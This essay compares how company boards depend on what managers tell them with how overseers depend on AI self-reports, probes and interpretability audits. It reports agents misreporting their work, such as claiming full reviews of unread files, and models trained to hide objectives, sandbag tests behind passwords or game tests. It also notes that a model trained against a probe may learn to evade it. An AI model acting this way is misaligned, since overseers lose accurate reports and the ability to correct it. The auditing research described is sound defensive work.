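# Can reading an AI's internals free its overseers from relying on what they are told?

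## What it means to depend on self-reported information

Oversight means checking on someone else's conduct with some power to step in, and most of it relies on information that the overseen party supplies. A self-report is information about a person, company or AI model that its subject chose or composed. Company directors work largely from self-reports, because the managers they supervise prepare the papers they read. People who oversee AI systems depend on self-reports too. Unlike directors, they can in principle also read the numbers a model computes while it works and the reasoning it writes down before it acts, because the model is a computer program. Researchers disagree about whether this frees overseers from self-reports or gives them self-reports in another form.

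Suppose an outside director, a board member who neither works for the company nor runs it, has to judge whether a food plant is safe from slides that the plant's manager prepared. Every figure on them may be true, but she cannot tell which test results the manager left out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* uses the term "information asymmetry" for this difference between what management has and what the board sees. Strine (2019), in the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, described a real case at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose listeria outbreak killed three people. According to a shareholder's complaint, which no trial had yet tested, management received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, while the board's minutes for that year contain only one remark on sanitation, that a recent audit "went well". An outside firm did that audit,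 and the manager who mentioned it to the board only chose to report it, so the definition of self-report has to cover choosing information as well as composing it.

People who assign work to AI agents also depend on self-reports. A coding agent plans and carries out software work over many steps, and the person who assigned the work often comes back hours later to a short message saying that the task is complete and no rules were broken. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader who had only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Those figures alone don't prove dishonesty, because any summary leaves things out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives stronger evidence of misleading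 reports. Its agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and in most of those runs (59–96%, depending on the model) the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) explicitly compares agents to human subordinates. When its test gave agents broken tools or mismatched sources, they typically guessed or substituted something else without telling the user.

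An overseer can avoid much of this dependence on self-reports without examining the model's internals. The software around an agent can log each file the agent opens and each command it runs, and the agent does not write that log. But the log records what the agent did, and may contain nothing about how uncertain it was, which plans it dropped, or why it took one route rather than another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that both logs and explanations make behaviour easier to trace but give no direct access to the internal state behind it.

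### Reliance on the model and reliance on the developer

Overseeing an AI system can involve two kinds of reliance that are easy to confuse. An overseer relies on the model when they have to believe what it says about its own aims, reasoning or conduct. An outsider relies on the developer when they have to believe the company that built the system, or get access from it. A tool can remove one kind of reliance without changing the other.

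Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's agent lies to customers. If the company asks the agent and passes on the answer, the regulator has to trust both. Suppose the company's engineers instead build a detector that reads the model's internal numbers, and run it over 10,000 conversations. It flags 40. An engineer reads those, decides they are all false alarms, and the company tells the regulator that it found no deception. The regulator no longer relies on the agent's answer, but she still has to trust the company about which conversations it tested, where it set the detector's threshold, how the engineer judged the 40, and whether the tested model is the one on sale. If she had her own access to the model but no detector, she could ask her own questions and wouldn't need the company's summary of the answers, but she would again have to decide whether to believe what the model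 told her.

Outside auditors of AI companies already face the first of these situations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, where an audit lasts a few weeks to a few months, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, they work mainly from evidence they gathered themselves and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. They could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible as of January 2026.

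Public lists of AI misbehaviour also depend on what companies report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents a company publishes with a model), 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. It cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The count therefore probably reflects how open companies are as much as how their AIs behave, and a company that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents.

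In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes how much people can observe about an AI system from which people it serves. He points out that a highly transparent system may still favour one group at another's expense. A developer who reads its own model perfectly has solved its own information problem, which is different from the public's.

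### The tools, and who must supply what

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. They change with every input, unlike the weights, the numbers that training fixes and that define the model. An outsider needs either the weights or a developer willing to run the model and record the activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained on an AI's activations to detect one property, such as deception. Its builder collects examples with and without the property, and the probe learns which patterns of activation separate them. People therefore have to choose the activations, the labelled examples and the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

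Interpretability is the set of methods for working out what a model's activations and weights represent and do. An interpretability audit investigates a model's aims or flaws using its internals as well as its answers. The auditors need deep access to the model for days or weeks, and often need the training data too.

Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It is ordinary text, so reading it takes no special equipment, but overseers can read it only if the developer shows it to them. Brundage and colleagues include it in the access a company gives an auditor even at the lowest of their audit levels.

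*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe auditors' access to AI. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study outputs. White-box access also lets her retrain the model and examine its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each internal number would alter the output). Developers worry that white-box access could lead to theft, so the paper describes a compromise in which the auditor runs any analysis she likes on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can study them without requesting access, though the training records usually stay private.

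### What an overseer can do to a model and not to a manager

An overseer can routinely replay a conversation with a model from any point, change one fact, and see whether the answer changes. If she fixes the random choices the software makes, she can often reproduce the original answer first, as a check. She can also start a thousand copies of the model and ask each a slightly different question, and no copy has access to what the others said unless someone connects them. A board, by contrast, cannot rerun its September meeting with one director asking about the listeria swabs, and a manager who has already answered a question remembers it and may well call a colleague.

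An overseer with the right access can go further and edit a model's chain of thought, deleting a sentence or inserting a false one, then let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, the sentence probably had little effect on it. She can also record every activation from the first word to the last. The equivalent for a manager would be a complete recording of his brain at work. However, the activations aren't labeled, and there are so many that a program or person must choose which ones to examine.

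Replay and copying need only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the ease of repeated querying among the reasons AI systems suit black-box audits, and treats the results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the model responds to an auditor as it would to a customer, and a model that can recognise a test may not.

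### Two views of what internals provide

The argument for reading internals is that they are evidence the subject did not compose. A manager writes a slide for its reader, whereas a network computes its activations to produce its next word, whether or not anybody looks. Those computations produce the behaviour, so to fake them a model would have to compute something else and still produce the intended behaviour. Casper and colleagues offer much of the supporting case. They argue that testing only a system's answers can mislead, since the system may pass a simple test for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the flaw. They also argue that interpretability tools give stronger assurance about what a system knows and can do. However, knowledge and capability are easier to assess than intent.

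Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite view on intent in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They borrow from economics, where a principal hands work to an agent who has private information and may have different goals. Economists distinguish hidden action (moral hazard), as when an employee slacks unobserved, from hidden information (adverse selection), as when a seller knows before the sale that a car is bad. They sort AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the principal does not share, the same way. It is moral hazard when a model works against its principal now and hides it, and adverse selection when a model behaves well to win trust and deployment that it means to use later.

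They give two reasons to expect the gap to last. Agents receive inputs, tools and context that the principal does not automatically see. And to inform the principal fully, someone would have to expose every tool call, retrieved document and reasoning trace, and the principal would have to process all of it, so delegation would save nothing. Some relevant information therefore stays unobserved. They answer the objection that better technology could let an overseer observe everything by arguing that models may hold task-relevant information in internal representations nobody can interpret. A principal who observed the internal states would then still have no reliable way to infer intent from them. They add that even if the asymmetry were not fundamental, the cost of monitoring would sustain it.

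Neither answer settles the matter. For the first, Rauba and colleagues cite research on localised computations and on circuits tied to specific actions, but that research did find something inside the models. Inferring intent from an internal state is harder, though the paper asserts this difficulty more than it demonstrates it. The second answer, about the resources required, applies much less to a probe, which runs automatically once built, than to a person reading transcripts by hand.

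Rauba and colleagues prefer to change what the agent gains by misbehaving, and a toy example shows why this is appealing. A mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work yields $2,000 of gold with probability two-thirds and $500 otherwise; slack work reverses the odds. Under a flat wage the miner slacks, so the owner pays the minimum of zero and expects $1,000. If she instead pays $100 only when the better result comes in, the miner works hard and she expects (2/3 × $1,900) + (1/3 × $500), or about $1,433, without watching the miner. Rauba and colleagues leave open what the equivalent of the $100 would be for a language model. Until someone answers that, overseers have to rely more on observation, which could in theory help a lot. LaCroix notes that in the idealised economic model, a principal who has the same information as the agent can design a contract that secures her interests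 even when their goals diverge.

The two views are partly compatible. A blood test doesn't depend on what the patient says, but a doctor still has to interpret it. Many of an overseer's questions are not about intent. Blue Bell's directors needed ten laboratory results, and an overseer can check records to see whether an agent opened a file. Intent becomes central when an overseer asks whether a model behaves well because of its aims or because it expects someone to be watching.

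### Three questions for each case

The same three questions apply to a board paper, a probe score and an evaluator's findings.

1. **Did the subject compose what the overseer reads?** The manager composed the slides, and the model did not compose its activations in that sense. Chain of thought is awkward, since the model does write it, and how well it matches what drove the answer (its faithfulness) is something researchers have to measure. For an outsider the question arises twice, because the developer may have composed the summary of evidence that the model did not compose.
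2. **Who selected and interpreted it?** In the regulator's example, an engineer on the company's payroll read the 40 flagged conversations. An auditor who chose the conversations and set the threshold herself would have learned something different from the same probe.
3. **Could the subject or the developer shape it once they knew someone was reading?** A manager who learns that directors now see every positive swab can order fewer swabs. A developer can train a model until a deception probe stops firing, and the training may have removed the deception or may have taught the model to carry it in a form the probe misses. The probe's score would look the same either way.

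## Outside directors and the managers who inform them

Outside directors usually have full-time jobs elsewhere, and most of what they know about a company comes from the executives they supervise. *The Role of Financial Reporting and Transparency in Corporate Governance*, a research review by Armstrong, Guay and colleagues, quotes the economist Michael Jensen's 1993 complaint that "the CEO almost always determines the agenda and the information given to the board". Jensen saw this as a defect of boards. Later economists asked how much a manager will choose to tell a board, given what the board may do with the information.

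### Why a manager may tell a tougher board less

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from a board's two jobs of advising the chief executive (CEO) and monitoring him. In their model, monitoring means taking a decision away from him. Directors do both jobs better when they know more about the company. The CEO wants the advice but doesn't want to lose the decision, partly because he and the shareholders prefer somewhat different projects and partly because he values being in charge.

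The model has four steps:

1. Shareholders choose a board with some degree of independence from the CEO. A more independent board finds it less costly to overrule him.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The CEO learns which set of options is relevant. Sometimes the directors learn this too, but sometimes only the CEO knows, and he decides whether to tell them.
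3. The directors have time to investigate one set of options. If they know the relevant set, they find out which project in it is best for shareholders, and if they don't, their research is useless. They also decide how much effort to put into taking control.
4. With a probability that depends on that effort, the board takes control and picks the project. Otherwise the CEO picks, after hearing the board's advice.

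The crucial result is that an informed board tries harder to take control. Uninformed directors gain little by overruling the CEO, because they would be guessing which project is best. Informed directors know, and they would rather impose that project than recommend it. In the model, a CEO with different preferences would use a precise recommendation to steer towards his own favourite, so the directors deliberately keep their advice vague, which makes it less informative. By telling the board what he knows, the CEO therefore gets better advice but also more intrusive supervision.

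Suppose, for illustration, that an informed board's advice is worth 4 to the CEO and keeping control of the decision is worth 10. If he tells the board what he knows, it takes control with probability 0.5, and if he keeps quiet, with probability 0.3. Telling gives him 4 + (0.5 × 10) = 9 and keeping quiet gives him 0.7 × 10 = 7, so he tells. Suppose instead that the directors are more independent, and take control with probability 0.9 if informed and 0.4 if not. Telling then gives him 4 + (0.1 × 10) = 5 and keeping quiet gives him 0.6 × 10 = 6, so he keeps quiet. When advice is worth 4 and control is worth 10, he withholds whenever telling would add more than 0.4 to the chance of losing control, however high that chance was to begin with.

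Adams and Ferreira derive the same condition in algebra. Write *I* for the board's independence (from 0 to 1), *g* for the distance between the CEO's favourite project and the shareholders', *b* for the value the CEO puts on control, and *s* for the uncertainty about the best project that remains after an informed board has advised him. An informed board takes control with probability *I*(*s* + *g*²) and an uninformed one with probability *Ig*², so disclosure raises the probability by *Is*. The CEO discloses as long as the improvement in advice is at least *Is*(*b* − *s*). Here *s* is subtracted from *b* because a CEO who is going to lose the decision anyway would rather lose it to an informed board. If the CEO values control enough, more independence increases his expected loss from disclosure without improving the advice, so he will stop disclosing once the board is independent enough.

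The best board for shareholders depends on how much the CEO cares. If he cares little, they can appoint a fully independent board and he will still talk to it. If he cares more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough to keep him talking. If he cares a great deal, a board that friendly would hardly supervise him, and they may prefer an independent board that learns nothing from him. An independent board that learns nothing from him is never the better choice when directors have almost no other way to learn the facts.

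Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules requiring more independent directors, which US authorities adopted after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, can hurt shareholders. They see less danger where a company has two boards, as in Germany, because different people then advise and supervise the CEO. In their 2003 version of *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, the CEO fears losing his job instead of his control over a project. He isn't sure how able he is, and the board intends to keep him based on what it knows so far. More information can only leave that decision unchanged or lead the board to fire him, so he has a reason to say little even if he has done nothing wrong.

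The argument applies more directly to AI developers than to AI models. A developer that lets outsiders study its model gets useful advice and some credibility, but risks an objection to its next release. It may therefore be most open with the evaluators who have the least power to act on what they learn. One way to check is to look at the limits on what evaluators may publish. A model can't choose to withhold its activations from an overseer who can record them. It might still choose whether to answer a question candidly, if it can tell that a candid answer would lead to retraining.

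### When silence counts against the manager

But in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that people with private information may disclose nearly all of it even if nobody forces them to. For this to happen, the audience must be able to verify the facts and must notice when somebody stays silent.

A hypothetical plant manager has a certificate from his latest hygiene inspection, with a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. He can show it to the board or withhold it, but he can't forge it, and he wants the directors to think well of the plant. If they assumed an average grade of 3 whenever he showed nothing, a manager with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing his certificate. The directors can work this out, so they take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. Now a manager with a 3 does better by showing his certificate too. That leaves 1 and 2, which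 average 1.5, so a manager with a 2 also shows his, and silence can only mean a 1. Through this process, which economists call unraveling, the directors learn the grade without having to demand the certificate, as long as they are suspicious when he doesn't show it.

If unraveling worked everywhere, overseers could treat every missing answer as a bad one, so they would have much less need to look inside anything. But it depends on conditions that boards often can't meet.

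The unraveling depends on directors knowing that the manager has something to show. If inspectors visited only half the plants this year, silence could mean a bad grade or no grade, and the unraveling would stop early. Managers with a 1 or a 2 would keep quiet, directors would read silence as about 2.6 on average, and only managers with a 3 or better would come forward. Adams and Ferreira use a version of this point to explain why their board doesn't simply punish a CEO who tells it nothing. If he often has nothing to tell, the board would often punish him when he was hiding nothing. They add that directors who spend little time at a company may not know what to ask for.

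A board learns little from claims that nobody can verify. Managers of clean and dirty plants alike will say that their staff take hygiene seriously, so hearing it does little to help the board tell which plants are clean.

Unraveling also requires information that is clearly good or bad news. The CEO's information in the friendly-boards model is neither, because he knows only which options are worth investigating. Directors who hear nothing from him therefore have no worst case to assume. He keeps quiet because of what they could do with the information, regardless of what they think of his silence.

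A company can partly solve this by deciding in advance what managers must report. Armstrong and colleagues use a distinction from accounting research between a commitment to disclose, which managers make before they know what the information will be, and voluntary disclosure, which they decide on after seeing it. If directors receive every listeria result on the first Monday of the month, a missing report is easy to notice. According to the complaint in the Blue Bell case, the ice-cream maker had no regular schedule for telling its directors about food safety, so a meeting where nobody mentioned listeria seemed normal. Similarly, a user who doesn't know which files a coding agent should have read may not notice what its final report leaves out. Laws that give outsiders the right to inspect a model are meant to create a commitment to disclose, since they apply whatever the inspection finds.

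### What outside directors know in practice

Researchers can rarely see what managers tell their boards. Adams and Ferreira concede that this makes their central prediction hard to test, and the available studies test it indirectly.

*What Do Independent Directors Know?*, by Ravina and Sapienza, uses directors' trades in their own company's shares to gauge how much they know about it. People who know a company well should buy at better moments than people who don't, and US law makes directors and executives report their trades. The study matched more than half a million such trades, made at 10,654 companies from 1986 to 2003, with later share prices, and compared executives with independent directors of the same company. Shares bought by executives beat the market by 12.1% on average over the next 180 trading days. Shares bought by independent directors did 2.1 percentage points worse, but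 still beat the market by about 10%.

That is a small gap if managers really withhold information from directors. Independent directors on the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, also did 1.9 points better than other independent directors at the same company. The gap between executives and independent directors was wider at the companies with the weakest shareholder rights, where executives beat the market by 21%, and it disappeared at the best-governed companies. Directors seem to know least, relative to managers, at the companies where shareholders most need them to be informed.

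Directors' share purchases probably overstate how well they hear about problems, since people buy on good news, which managers have little reason to hide. Sales are harder to interpret because people also sell to spread their risk, and sales in general didn't beat the market. Ravina and Sapienza therefore examined sales before sharp falls in the share price and around restatements, when a company corrects its published accounts. Independent directors did beat the market on those sales. But a director can sense that a company is in trouble without knowing what the trouble is, so share trades can't show whether a board would have heard about ten positive listeria tests.

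Researchers can also compare companies that have many outside directors with companies that have few, but companies choose their boards. A company whose business is hard to explain may appoint few outsiders for that reason. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, point out that a graph of two companies would suggest that one should copy the other even if each already had the best board for its circumstances. Researchers have therefore looked for companies that new rules forced to change their boards.

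Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, studied companies that regulation had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where learning was hard. This fits the friendly-boards model, but also the simpler explanation that outsiders struggle to understand a complicated company even when its managers are willing to talk.

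Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, asked whether companies become more open when their boards become more independent. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq told most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Some already had one and others had to change, so the researchers could make comparisons across 1,849 companies. Dealers sell shares for more than they pay for them, and part of that gap protects them against traders who know more than they do. The researchers used that part of the gap to measure secrecy. A typical rise of 18 percentage points in the proportion of independent directors went with a fall of roughly 6% in this measure. Managers also published forecasts more often.

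So more independence doesn't always mean less information. But forecasts became less precise after the change at companies whose managers were hard to remove, either because insiders owned many shares or because many independent directors had joined under the current CEO. This is roughly what one would expect of managers who value control and can withhold information. The study measured what the public could learn, and a manager could in principle tell the market more without telling the board more.

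### The case for insiders, and for not knowing everything

Independence rules can also push out inside directors, the executives with board seats who can explain the company to outside directors. Armstrong, Guay and colleagues cite research that found better financial reporting at companies whose chief financial officer sat on the board. They caution that the seat may not be the cause, since companies may offer one mainly to finance chiefs who are already good. Most inside directors also owe their careers to the CEO, so their accounts of the company are only partly independent of the CEO's.

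The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened board oversight in the US. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies then replaced insiders with outside directors who had social ties to management. Shareholders might want such directors because managers will talk to them, but managers might want them because they won't ask much. We can't distinguish the two motives from this pattern alone.

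Some economists argue that a board is better off not trying to learn everything. Bengt Holmström, quoted by Armstrong, Guay and colleagues, warned that managers will withhold information they share only with people they trust from an overly inquisitive board. He advised boards to give managers some freedom in exchange for that information. Earlier work by Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi suggests that a manager who expects interference also has less reason to find things out. Monitoring also takes up directors' time. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored better, with less excess pay and less manipulation of earnings, but their companies made worse acquisitions.

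An overseer who reads activations doesn't have to make this bargain with the model, because a fixed network computes the same activations for the same input no matter how many people record them. The overseer may still have to make it with the developer, whose staff can stop handing over the records.

### When the CEO can ask an AI instead

A board's bargain with its CEO works only while the CEO needs the board's advice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a CEO who can instead consult an AI system privately and at almost no cost.

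In their model, the CEO finds a possible deal and then learns whether she can assess it. If she can't, she may ask the board, which will probably get it right, but asking reveals that she is less able than the directors hoped. A tough board will then replace her, while a weak one will keep her. Shareholders determine the chance of a tough board when they choose its members, and the company offers the CEO a bonus for a successful deal.

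In their graphs, Ferreira and Li assume that the board solves a problem with probability 0.6 and that the CEO values keeping her job at 0.048, on a scale where a successful deal is worth 1 to the company. Their formulas then give a bonus of 0.04 and a board that is tough half the time. If she asks the board for help, she expects 0.6 × 0.04 from the bonus and 0.5 × 0.048 from her job, or 0.048 in all. If she says nothing, she gets no bonus but certainly keeps her job, which is also worth 0.048, so she is just willing to ask. If she had an AI that solved a fifth of the problems she can't, consulting it in secret would be worth (0.2 × 0.04) + 0.048 = 0.056, and she would no longer tell the board.

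Shareholders in the model anticipate this and choose a friendlier board. The chance of a tough board falls from 50% to about 28%, the bonus falls to about 0.033, and the CEO goes back to asking for help. The board therefore still hears from her, even though AI advice weakens her reason to inform it. But directors more often keep a CEO they should replace, and the company is worth less. The CEO gains nothing, because lower pay cancels out her greater job security.

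An AI that improves the CEO's own skills also leads to lower pay and a friendlier board, but in that case the company gains overall. Giving directors AI as well weakens the effect on monitoring, but reverses it only if the AI helps directors considerably more than it helps CEOs.

These are theoretical results, and they assume that shareholders adjust the board correctly and in time. If a company adopted AI faster than it changed its board, its directors could hear less for years in the meantime. The model also assumes that the CEO's conversations with the AI stay private. A company could log them and let the audit committee read the logs, although a CEO who knew this might use a different AI.

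### Getting information past the manager

Directors can also look for information that doesn't come through the CEO. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect wrongdoing directly, and think it can at best rely on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Companies have also set up a few channels of their own that bypass the CEO.

Internal auditors are employees who check the company's records and controls. Their head commonly reports to the audit committee as well as to an executive, so they can take an awkward finding to the directors without persuading the CEO first. But internal auditors work alongside the people they check, and executives may have a say in their next job.

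Whistleblower channels can turn up things that no auditor thought to look for. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of US-listed companies to give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously. These channels reveal a problem only if an employee knows about it, recognises it as a problem and trusts the promise of anonymity.

External auditors are outside accountants who give an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fair. The company pays them, but at US-listed companies the audit committee, not management, appoints and oversees them. Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, auditors treat evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. They also treat evidence they obtained directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents as more reliable than copies. To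 check a cash balance, an auditor would ideally write to the bank and have it reply directly to them. The finance department may have a genuine statement in its files, but somebody there could have altered it before handing it over.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen when a company helps supply the information used to check it. Wirecard claimed to hold large sums in Asian bank accounts managed by trustees. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY, its auditor, had for years not asked a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion of this money, relying instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Wirecard later claimed that the money was at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and called the documents showing its balances false. EY refused to approve the accounts,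 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency.

EY's evidence nominally came from a third party. But the trustee was part of an arrangement that Wirecard had set up, and a company can write a balance on a bank's letterhead itself. The fraud was exposed once the banks themselves were asked.

Warnings had come earlier by other routes. Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, raised suspicions inside the company in 2018, and documents he kept later helped the Financial Times report on them. Germany's financial regulator responded to the reporting by temporarily banning new bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists. Wirecard also had the separate supervisory board that Adams and Ferreira see as a remedy for the disclosure problem. Separating advice from supervision may make a CEO more willing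 to talk to his advisers, but it doesn't give the supervisors their own way to check with the bank.

An outside auditor of an AI model can end up in EY's position. If the developer runs the model, records the activations and sends them to her, they are closer to the trustee's screenshot than to a letter from the bank. To get the kind of evidence auditors rank highest, she would have to choose the inputs, control the recording and confirm for herself that the weights match the deployed model's.

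## Audits that look for a planted hidden objective

When an auditor examines a model's internals and finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or the auditor's method may have missed a flaw. To test the method, researchers hide a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

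### How Anthropic hid the objective, and who found it

The objective concerned reward models, which are separate models that developers commonly use to score a language model's answers. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make systematic mistakes. One might, for example, give higher scores to longer answers even when they are no better. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would try to get high scores from reward models even where this made its answers worse for users.

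The researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that presented them as established facts about reward models. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases, leaving a few out. Finally, they trained it not to admit the objective when asked. The model also exploited biases they had left out, which it could have learned about only from the documents. This suggests that it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

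Three of the teams received the model's training data and its weights, which let them record its activations. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. Each team had up to three days. Only the three teams with fuller access found the objective.

The winning teams had both the internals and the training data, so the internals may not have made the difference. The training data included the documents about the biases, and a team that searched it for strange passages could come close to reading the answer. The winners used interpretability, searches of the data and unusual ways of prompting the model, so the result supports deep access in general more than any one part of it. Four teams are also too few to show how much luck was involved.

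One of the prompting methods described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to the model's internals. It has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret when answering as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

### From activations to a hypothesis

The interpretability method in the experiment was the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that splits a language model's activations into parts people can name. It is needed because a single unit of the language model may respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that the unit is active reveals little.

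*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. Write *x* for the list of activations at one point in the text. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *h*, in which each entry is the strength of one feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *h*:

- *h* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
- *x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

Here the *W*s and *b*s are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a simple function that often just sets negative values to zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

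‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activations. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how much this sum counts.

Suppose, as a toy case, that the activations are just two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three features that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly by using 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or by using 5 units of the third alone. The strengths add up to 7 with two features but only 5 with one, so the second term makes training favour the single feature. Over millions of passages, this tends to produce features that are rarely active and that each correspond to something fairly specific.

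The features come without names. To label a feature, someone has to collect the passages in which it is most active and work out what they have in common. Researchers often give this job to another language model. An auditor then needs a way to choose among thousands of features. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general questions through the model under investigation, recorded the activations at one layer, and took the 50 strongest features at each position in the text. A language model then discarded positions where the features had no common theme.

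One of their models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to a specific law. Its strongest features included those for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. An AI agent acting as the auditor saw these, guessed that the flaw involved AI policy, and questioned the model about it until the bias became obvious. The agent identified the flaw in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 when it could only chat with the model.

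The agent could not tell from the features which way the model leaned, since a model that strongly favoured regulation might well have activated the same ones. The features narrowed down what to ask, but the agent still had to question the model. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

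An auditor who reads features therefore relies on whoever trained the autoencoder, labelled the features and set the filter.

### Agents in place of human teams

Human auditors can play a game like Anthropic's only once, because afterwards they know the hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times.

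The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run it guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent found the 2025 model's hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to stick with its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

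Anthropic found that interpretability and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning, so the contributions of internals and data were again hard to separate. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

Two other agents did narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and 88% of its attempts produced tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

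### Where internals helped and where they didn't

In AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method trained the model on example answers that kept the behaviour secret, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

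The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. This standard is generous because in a real audit nobody would tell the auditor which of its ten guesses to believe.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using internals. It had another language model write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse on average than the best tools that didn't use internals. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder method.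 On models trained with the harsher method, agents with these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents who only chatted.

Extra evidence shouldn't make a careful auditor worse, so the agents were probably using it badly. One white-box tool adjusted the activations to make the model more honest, but the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agents followed these false leads and succeeded only 22.3% of the time, though a stronger agent might ignore them. It's therefore hard to tell from AuditBench how much useful information the activations contained. But AuditBench does show that a regulator who gets white-box access will also need people or agents who can use it.

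Reading internals worked better in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately perform below their ability. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperforms on those tests could be released with too few.

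A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them strange habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

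In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, but missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three normal models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, which is still fewer than guessing would get on average.

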